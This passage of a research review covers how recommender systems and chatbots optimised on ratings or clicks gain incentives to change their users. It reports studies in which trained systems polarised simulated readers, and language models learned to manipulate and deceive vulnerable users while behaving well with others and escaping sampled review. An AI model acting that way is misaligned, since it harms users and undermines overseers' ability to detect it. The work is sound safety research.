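A system can intend an effect on users without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that is rewarded only for getting users to watch. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama, and they all watch anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. The system can get everyone to watch either by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone addictive content. Suppose also that the addictive content works by creating a craving. A system that shows everyone this content intends the craving, because if users were certain to have the craving anyway, showing them all comedy would work just as well. But there is no instrumental control incentive on the craving, because such an incentive would have to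 hold for every optimal policy, and the policy of matching tastes gains nothing from the craving.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. A diagram used to assess intention must therefore represent the world as the agent understands it.

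A language model's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. This suggests that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend them to say "apple".

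The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was about. Designers who test an adviser this way need to fix an outcome without giving the adviser other reasons to change its behaviour.

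### Limits of the diagram

A path shows that an incentive is possible for some choice of functions and probabilities, but not whether a particular system has that incentive or how strong it is. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that similar tests for other incentives can indicate incentives that a system doesn't have. They suggest this may be rare, because a related theorem shows that variables connected in a causal diagram are statistically dependent under almost all probability distributions. But designers sometimes deliberately choose a distribution that makes connected variables independent.

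One such exception is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system whose operators flip a coin for every question. On heads, they read the answer and give the system a reward of zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was correct. A single diagram of both cases has an arrow from the answer to the world, which matters only on heads, and an arrow from the world to the reward, which matters only on tails. Together the arrows form a path that meets the criterion, even though the system can never gain by changing the world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues avoid this false positive by drawing a separate diagram for each side of the coin.

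A wrong diagram can also hide an incentive, and the mistake may not be detectable from data. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can predict the same data under every policy but imply different incentives. Suppose that posts completely determine users' opinions. In one diagram, posts affect opinions, which affect clicks. In the other, posts affect opinions and clicks separately, and opinions don't affect clicks. Only the first diagram allows an incentive to change opinions, but a company could try every possible policy for choosing posts without finding out which diagram is right. To find out, researchers would have to change opinions some other way while keeping the posts the same.

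The arrows into the utility node are easier to draw because designers write the objective and can check in their code whether a user's rating enters the score. Whether the diagram needs an arrow from the message to the user's tastes depends on how people respond to the message, and omitting that arrow without evidence amounts to assuming that the adviser is harmless.

### Several messages and several agents

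The theorem covers a single decision, but most advisers send many messages to the same person. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice of an entire policy can count as one decision. Treating it that way hides which message exploits which change in the user, so some recent work analyzes the decisions separately.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to one action at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action affects the next state, which affects all later states and rewards, so the system has control incentives on all of them. MONA is a training method that rewards an action only for its immediate result and for the approval of an overseer, who can consider the longer term. A system trained this way has a control incentive on the current step's state and rewards but not on later ones.

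In the earlier example, an adviser could persuade a saver to enjoy frequent trading, which benefits the adviser only through higher ratings in later months. If each month is one step and the overseer does not favour the persuasion, the adviser no longer gains from it. The method would not stop an adviser from flattering a saver during a conversation to get a better rating at the end, because the whole path from flattery to rating lies within one step.

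*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses the concept of strategic reliance to describe links between decisions. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the policy for the second can change which policy is best for the first. Persuading the saver in January to enjoy trading is worthwhile only if the adviser uses later messages to take advantage of the new taste. Designers who fix the later messages to discourage trading may remove the reason for the earlier persuasion.

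Treating the user as a chance node becomes less realistic if users adapt to the adviser, for example by clicking on things just to train their feed. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that multi-agent influence diagrams, unlike ordinary ones, can represent this kind of strategic interaction because they give each participant their own decisions and utilities. The paper also introduces causal Bayesian games for cases where the causal structure is uncertain.

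### Optimal policies and trained systems

All these results describe optimal policies, but training may produce a policy that isn't optimal. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The objective rewarded getting the coin, so the causal diagram had a path from the agent's actions through the coin to its reward. But when researchers placed the coin in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places did learn to go after them.

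An adviser could fail to learn a form of manipulation that its target rewards, perhaps because its training never included a user whose tastes could change. It could also learn a habit, such as flattery, that keeps changing users after developers switch to a target that no longer rewards it.

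## When optimising the user's response rewards changing the user

A causal diagram shows that targets based on ratings, clicks or viewing time could reward an adviser for changing its users. To work out whether they do, we also need to know how much reward the adviser gives up while it changes a user, how much it gains afterwards, and how many of the user's later responses count in its training.

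### Rewards that change with the person

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which a system's actions can also change a person's state of mind, θ. The probabilities then take the form

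T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which is the chance that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state of mind θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ.

A recommender system trained to maximise total clicks uses the one for the user's current state of mind at every step, so its objective is

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

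Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. They illustrate it with Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state but at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. The totals below assume that doing nothing earns 0 while Bob is in his natural state.

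| Steps counted | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 |

After two steps, converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist has earned the system as much total reward as not converting him, and from the third step it has earned more. If the steps continue forever and future rewards are discounted, converting him earns more whenever the discount factor γ is above one half. But Bob initially wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist.

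Asking users to rate advice after they receive it strengthens the incentive to change them. The system has to wait until the third step only because Bob judges the first exposure as the person he was before it. If he rated it afterwards, he would give it 100 straight away. Carroll and colleagues confirm that when Bob judges from his final state of mind, manipulation is optimal even with a horizon of one step. Persuasion in the three-fund example also needed only one message and one rating.

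Adding up the original and converted Bob's scores assumes that a point from one is worth the same as a point from the other, and the ratings don't establish this. One might object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 is too small, and his penalty should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one, so that converting him would never raise the total score. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

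The real-time reward can even favour influence that a person opposes in every state of mind. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in the first state of mind, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the second. Influence puts the person in the second state for the next step, and inaction puts them in the first. Over ten steps starting in the first state, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but influence earns more in total because both actions score higher in the second state. An adviser could exploit the same pattern by putting users in a mood to rate generously.

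Influence is not always bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of the conspiracy example also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where an AI personal trainer's nudges turn a tired person into an energetic one. A formula that contains only ratings gives the same result for the trainer and the conspiracy feed.

### Why a long horizon can reward influence

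Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a certain class of tasks, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. These tasks have finitely many situations and actions, every action has a deterministic result, and the person has two possible states of mind. The person starts in the first state, enters the second only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and can never return to the first.

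The theorem compares two long-run averages. One is the highest reward per step that the system can get without ever influencing the person. The other is the reward per step that some policy gets after influencing them. If the second is higher by some fixed margin, every policy that maximises the real-time reward influences the person when the horizon is long enough.

The system loses a limited number of points by influencing the user, while the benefit keeps growing. Suppose the system gives up C points in total to bring about the change and then gains about g extra points per step. After n further steps its net gain is about gn − C, which is positive once n is larger than C/g. The task allows only finitely many policies of the relevant kind, so at some long enough horizon a policy that influences the user scores higher than every policy that doesn't.

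In the earlier savings example, persuasion lowered the total rating by two points at first, then added one point in each later month, so the total was higher than without persuasion from the fourth month. If it had added only a hundredth of a point in each later month, it would have needed 200 of those months to break even, but the total would still have been higher eventually.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conspiracy example doesn't meet them, since Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, yet influencing him still increases the system's reward. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't predict whether or how soon real training would produce a policy that influences the user.

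### Clickbait and the limits of a short horizon

Training advisers only on immediate responses can backfire, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so they respond less well to later ones. Training on immediate clicks doesn't penalise this, because the losses come later.

Suppose a trusting reader gives 3 points to real news and 5 to clickbait. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions the reader, who then gives 1 point to news and 0 to clickbait. If only one step counts, clickbait scores higher, 5 to 3. If ten steps count, starting with clickbait scores at most 14, while showing news throughout scores 30. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

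The best ten-step plan still includes clickbait, however. It shows news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 32, because there are no later responses for the final clickbait to worsen. A system that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and makes a new plan after each one behaves differently. If it looks two steps ahead, it plans to show news and then clickbait, but after showing the news it makes the same plan again, so it never shows the clickbait. "A horizon of two steps" can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on whether the system replans after each step.

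Influencing the user can also be optimal at medium horizons but not at short or long ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Its total reward is higher than that of inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. A designer therefore can't assume that a system is safe at medium horizons because it passed tests at one short horizon and one long one.

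Shortening the horizon can prevent training from discovering forms of influence that take longer than the horizon to carry out, and can remove the reward for forms whose benefits come too late to count. But it still rewards any influence that raises the score immediately, and it leaves out later damage that would have lowered the score. Lengthening the horizon has the opposite effects, so a company that does so to get rid of clickbait might reward the system for encouraging addiction instead. A system with a very short horizon may also be less useful, because teaching someone a difficult idea can take many steps.

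The length of a system's horizon isn't always obvious. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks one video at a time according to how much viewing time it is likely to bring over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The program doesn't explicitly plan later videos, but its developers regularly retrain the prediction model on sessions that the latest version of the recommender produced, and the viewing time in those sessions depends on the later recommendations too. Each round of retraining can therefore improve the overall strategy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. Developers of a chatbot could likewise mistake long-horizon training for short-term training if they scored each reply by a rating from the end of the conversation.

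### What simulated recommenders learned

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit their own effects on the future when their designers intend them to optimise only for the present. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a news feed changes its readers' interests. In the paper, an incentive is hidden if a learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

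In one of their tests, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move, choosing to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point at the next step, so constant cooperation earns more (0 per step) than constant defection (−½). The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which should have made the program ignore the later gain and defect. Cooperation was therefore the failure they were looking for, even though it brought more reward in the long run. Like converting Bob, cooperating means a loss now and a larger gain later.

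Programs that used a basic learning method almost always defected. They often learned to cooperate when population-based training was added with large populations. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. One likely reason for the change is that selection favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, which gave the training a longer horizon than the discount factor suggested.

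Q-learning, another short-sighted method, failed without a population. It estimates the value of each available action, and in three of five runs it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time, as if it were looking ahead. The program usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −½. This made cooperation look better, although defecting earns half a point more at any particular step.

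Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Most of the difference between the training methods arose because population-based training produced more accurate recommenders. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at accuracies above 60%, and less at low accuracies.

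They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a program that gives up reward to cause a change doesn't collect the benefit. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game, usually to about the level of basic training, but it did not work well in the news simulation. The experiments therefore show that the programs learned a behaviour the designers had tried to rule out, but not how easily real readers change, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated readers changed.

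Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used ordinary long-horizon training, with a discount factor of 0.999. Their recommender showed a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other sources. When left-wing or right-wing users received an article from the opposing side, they tended to become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

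The recommender was given only the number of articles it had offered from each source and the number of those the user had clicked on, not the user's opinions. With left-wing users, it still learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the strong left user, each right-wing article initially lost the recommender an average of 0.3 clicks, while each later left-wing article could gain it up to 0.35.

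Two further results suggest that the recommender was exploiting its effect on users. It didn't use the strategy on centrist users, whom the simulation made impossible to polarise, but did use it on kinds of partisan user that were absent from its training. A simple alternative, which recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Yet Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender several times and kept getting the polarising strategy.

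The system again learned this behaviour in a simulation designed to contain the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Commercial recommenders mostly use versions with neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might settle on a less effective and less harmful policy.

### Chatbots trained to win approval

A recommender can only choose among existing articles, but a language model can write a different message for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave appropriately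 with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Further safety training and using a second model to filter out harmful replies during training helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

This behaviour was learned with artificial users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew a few months later used feedback from real users, but this was only one of several changes that may have made the model flatter people.

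El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models competing for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, which the table below covers, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

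The first column of figures shows how far above 50% the trained model's win rate against the original model was. The other two show the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
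| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. But misleading claims and approval didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more votes, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

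El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy the product than the original model's would. Training on simulated customers therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people too. If GPT-4o's figures are accurate, most of this improvement must have come from something other than deception, such as clearer or more appealing writing. GPT-4o judged only 2.6% of the pitches misleading, and even if participants had chosen every one of those, that would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to a win rate of 50%.

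The simulated voters' tastes stayed the same, so the models learned to appeal to a fixed audience, whereas the polarising recommender learned to make its audience easier to please. An adviser optimised for ratings can do either, and a single round of votes on a message isn't enough to tell which.

### What real users reward

The strongest evidence about real ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examines conversations with the chatbot Claude. The researchers used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead users to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. The classifier found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in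 1,300. It found moderate or severe risks of any kind in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to have a thumbs up. Rewarding a chatbot for thumbs up might therefore also reward these conversations.

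Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average. In some of these cases, the chatbot had agreed with a conspiracy theory, and the user had thanked it and then acted on the belief. We would expect such ratings if the conversation had changed the user who gave them. By contrast, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a romantic message the chatbot had written, which they then regretted. If they had rated the conversation before sending the message, their ratings would not have reflected that regret.

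These results are evidence of an incentive, but they don't prove that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who bring personal problems to a chatbot might give higher ratings whatever it says. Ratings can also favour better advice. In the fund experiment, investors were somewhat more satisfied when the chatbot had promoted the better fund. The researchers also found that the share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't determine whether this was due to changes in the chatbot, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings, so the trend isn't evidence that training on ratings had made the chatbot worse.

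Companies don't usually train a chatbot directly on thumbs up, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 possible replies to each. The preference model then chose the best reply from larger and larger groups of these. The share of disempowering replies among those it chose barely changed as the groups grew. It would have risen if the model favoured such replies.

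So this preference model did not share the apparent bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not correct for it either. If a chatbot already tends to take decisions out of users' hands, training it with such a model would probably do little to stop it. The test measured only what the preference model rewards and did not involve training a chatbot on it, so it doesn't show what behaviour a chatbot would learn.

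In Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to manipulate participants in some conversations, so the results don't show that training on ratings would produce this behaviour. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. Training an adviser on ratings favours whichever tactics raise the rating most, even if the adviser rarely uses them. Its developers could therefore count fewer manipulative messages after each round of training while the remaining ones became more effective.

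## Optimising the decision a person makes with advice

People usually ask for advice because they hope to decide better than they would alone. The outcome target rewards an adviser for helping them do so, according to an independent measure. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic aid wants its doctors to treat more patients correctly, whether or not the doctors enjoy using it.

Designers often train such software on the accuracy of its recommendations instead, which can lead to worse decisions.

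### Why the most accurate recommendation can be the wrong one

McLaughlin and Spiess demonstrate the conflict with an online hiring game. Each of 1,083 participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, and could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. All the applicants for engineering roles were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

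Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so software that maximises its own accuracy recommends hiring all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help, and only one of the other three was good. "Don't hire" is therefore the more useful recommendation for type E, as long as participants ignore it for engineers.

The researchers randomly gave participants either no software or one of four algorithms.

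| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | don't hire | silent | hire | hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | don't hire | silent | hire | don't hire | 80.1% |

A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right 76% of the time with the predictive algorithm and 72% with the complementary one. Yet participants made the right decision more often with the complementary algorithm, by 5.4 percentage points. Their accuracy with it also exceeded the 76% that the best algorithm could have achieved alone. The difference between the complementary algorithm and complementary triage could easily be due to chance.

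The researchers could design such good recommendations because they had invented the applicants. They knew exactly what participants could see and which applicants were good, and a company rarely knows either of these things.

### Potential decisions and compliance

In the model behind the experiment, the message m can be 1 (hire), 0 (don't hire) or ∅ (no recommendation). The manager also has private information about the applicant, perhaps from an interview. There are three potential decisions for each applicant, D(1), D(0) and D(∅). As each can be "hire" or "don't hire", there are eight possible patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four kinds of response:

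- ignore: the manager makes the same decision whatever the message
- comply: the manager follows either recommendation
- defy: the manager does the opposite of either recommendation
- change: any recommendation, whichever way it points, reverses the decision the manager would have made without one.

They then assume that a recommendation can only move a manager towards what it recommends, so that D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1). This condition, called monotonicity, rules out defying and changing. It is plausible for sensible software but can fail. For instance, if an algorithm made recommendations only about bad applicants, a manager might take even "hire" as a warning.

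Under monotonicity, two variables describe the manager's response to each applicant. The active decision, A, is the decision the manager makes if the software gives no recommendation. Compliance, C, is 1 if the manager would follow a recommendation and 0 otherwise. The same manager can follow recommendations about sales applicants and ignore those about engineers.

The value of an advising rule then splits into two parts:

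average result = result if people carried out every recommendation + gain or loss from their deviations.

The first part uses unaided decisions wherever the software makes no recommendation. The second also includes any change the software's presence makes to those decisions, since a manager may think harder about an applicant without a recommendation. Training for accuracy improves only the first part. In the hiring game, the predictive algorithm's 76.2% consists of 76 points from the recommendations and 0.2 from deviations, while the complementary algorithm's 81.6% consists of 72 points from the recommendations and 9.6 from deviations.

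The model also identifies which applicants matter. A "hire" recommendation makes no difference if the manager would have hired the applicant anyway or will ignore the advice. Its value for applicants with characteristics x therefore depends on

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x, A = 0, C = 1],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the results of hiring and not hiring. This is the average benefit of hiring those applicants whom the manager would otherwise reject but will hire if the software recommends it. The average over all applicants with characteristics x, which an accuracy-trained algorithm uses, can have the opposite sign.

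All this assumes that the message affects the result only through the decision. The assumption fails if, for example, a manager hires someone against the software's recommendation and then gives the new employee less support because of it.

### Learning which recommendations help

A company that has never used such software has no data on compliance, but it may have records of its managers' unaided decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule called learning from mistakes that uses these records. For each kind of applicant, the software recommends hiring if the ones managers rejected would, on average, have been worth hiring. It recommends against hiring if the ones they hired were, on average, not worth it. If both conditions hold, it corrects the more harmful set of mistakes, and if neither holds, it makes no recommendation.

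This rule provably gives the best worst-case result under two further assumptions. The first is that people are at least as likely to comply when their unaided decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. The second is that having the software does not worsen the decisions they make without its help.

How much advice to give depends on how much more often people comply when they are wrong than when they are right. Of the type-A applicants whom unaided participants hired, 43% were bad. If participants complied equally often whether they were right or wrong, recommending against type A would reverse 57 good decisions for every 43 bad ones, so the software should give no advice. If they complied twice as often when wrong, it would reverse 86 bad decisions for every 57 good ones, so the software should make the recommendation. The designer would have to assume that participants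 complied roughly four times as often when wrong to arrive at the successful complementary algorithm, which also recommends against type E. The designer cannot test that assumption using records of unaided decisions.

Alternatively, the designer can collect data on compliance by randomly assigning cases to different advising rules, then adopt the message that led to the best results for each kind of applicant. This works if people respond to a message the same way whichever rule it comes from.

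The hiring game casts doubt on that condition. Choosing the best message for each personality type produces the triage algorithm, which should therefore have done at least as well as any of the others. But participants who used it made 78.8% of decisions correctly, 2.8 percentage points fewer than those with the complementary algorithm. The method may have picked the wrong messages by chance. More likely, people interpreted "hire" in light of the algorithm's other recommendations. Designers who combine the best parts of several rules should therefore test the combination as well.

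### Advice that people follow only some of the time

The problem gets worse when one decision leads to another. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who follows each recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what they did before.

In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, software recommends a new first step, such as an unfamiliar treatment, followed by the correct second step. Doctors who never use the new treatment score 0.50, and doctors who follow both recommendations score 0.55. But a doctor who starts the treatment and then falls back on old habits makes a serious mistake. If doctors follow each recommendation half the time, a quarter of patients suffer that mistake and the average score falls to 0.275. The advice does harm here unless doctors follow it at least 95% of the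 time, and with different numbers the loss can be made arbitrarily large.

Partial adherence can also help, because people sometimes override bad advice. In a variant of the example where neither the doctors' habits nor the software's plan is ideal, a mixture of the two does better than either alone.

Adherence-aware advice takes these responses into account when choosing what to recommend. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the adherence level vary with the situation and the recommendation, and allow the adviser to stay silent. They also subtract a fixed penalty, β, from the adviser's reward each time it gives advice. The best adviser then gives advice only when advising now and advising well afterwards would raise the person's expected total reward by at least β over staying silent for the rest of the task. A larger β limits advice to more important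 moments. The adviser rarely advises experts or people who would ignore it.

A large experiment suggests that people's own habits can change, unlike those of the person in that model. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant first estimated this for each of 50 defendants without advice. For each defendant, a separate program then decided whether to show the participant an algorithm's estimate, after which they could revise their own. Noti and Chen had trained this program on earlier participants' answers to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person.

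The score below is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. False positives are defendants who kept to the terms but whom participants rated more than 30% likely to break them. False negatives are defendants who broke the terms despite a lower rating.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
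| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the trained program chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The trained program showed the estimate in 37% of cases and led to a better score than showing it every time. The last row, which requires knowing how each case turned out, shows how much the score could improve if the estimate were shown at better times. But the trained program's advantage depends on how one counts mistakes. With the program, participants wrongly suspected far fewer defendants, but they overlooked more than half of those who later broke the terms.

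When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, participants who always saw it adopted it exactly in 31% of cases, compared with 74% for those who saw it only when the program chose to show it. Some of this difference may be because the program picked more useful moments. But even when the timing was random, people who saw fewer estimates tended to follow them more closely.

Constant advice can also weaken the judgement that makes it useful to have a person decide. It affected participants' first estimates, which they made before seeing any advice on that case. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People without advice did so 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates were on average. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped giving zero, while those who saw them selectively still gave it in 11% of cases.

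### Comparing a judge, a risk score and both

Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell whether advice improved a decision. When a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, releases an arrested person without requiring a cash payment, the court later finds out whether that person misses a hearing or commits a new crime. When the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. This is called the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes researchers see.

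Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimate how a risk-scoring system changes judges' error rate without knowing the total error rate. They randomise whether the judge sees the system's recommendation, and count a decision as correct if the judge releases someone who would behave well or sets cash bail for someone who would not. Because assignment is random, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well if released, apart from chance. Suppose the judge releases 60 such people per 100 cases without the score and 63 with it. The score must then have prevented three unnecessary demands for cash bail per 100 cases, even though nobody knows how many remain.

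They can also compare the judge with a system that would follow the score automatically. The trial had no group whose cases were decided this way, and when the score favoured release but the judge set bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released. The data therefore give only a range for this comparison. The range is narrower when the judge and the score agree more often.

In 1,891 cases, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% but did not significantly reduce errors. Decisions based on the score alone, or made by the language model Llama 3 given the same information, would have been harsher than the judge's, with substantially more unnecessary cash bail. The best rule the researchers found was to show the score only for people with several high risk ratings, and even this would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.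 These interim results cover about 40% of the trial, so the full trial could still reveal a benefit.

Lay participants in Noti and Chen's experiment improved with similar advice, so success in a simulated task is weak evidence that such advice would help professionals. The wider evidence is also mixed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles. People with an algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of them.

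Even though the outcomes here are recorded, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the unaided judge over the score alone if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without cash bail. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive.

### When there is no independent measure

The outcome target needs a measure that reflects what matters and that the advice doesn't bias. Survival after treatment meets both conditions reasonably well. A new employee's output may too, but a manager's later appraisal of that employee may not, because the original recommendation could bias the manager.

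College advising is a harder case. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where specially trained advisers used software that flagged students at risk of failing. Compared with students who had ordinary advisers, their students had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. These measures don't depend on the students' opinions of the advice, but they took years to collect and reflect the whole programme, including the human advisers. None of the ten other institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit.

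Students also want more than good grades and graduation. An adviser could improve both by steering students into easier subjects, a risk that Schechtman and colleagues mention in connection with predictive software and minority students. Students steered this way might graduate on time but without the preparation they need for the career they wanted.

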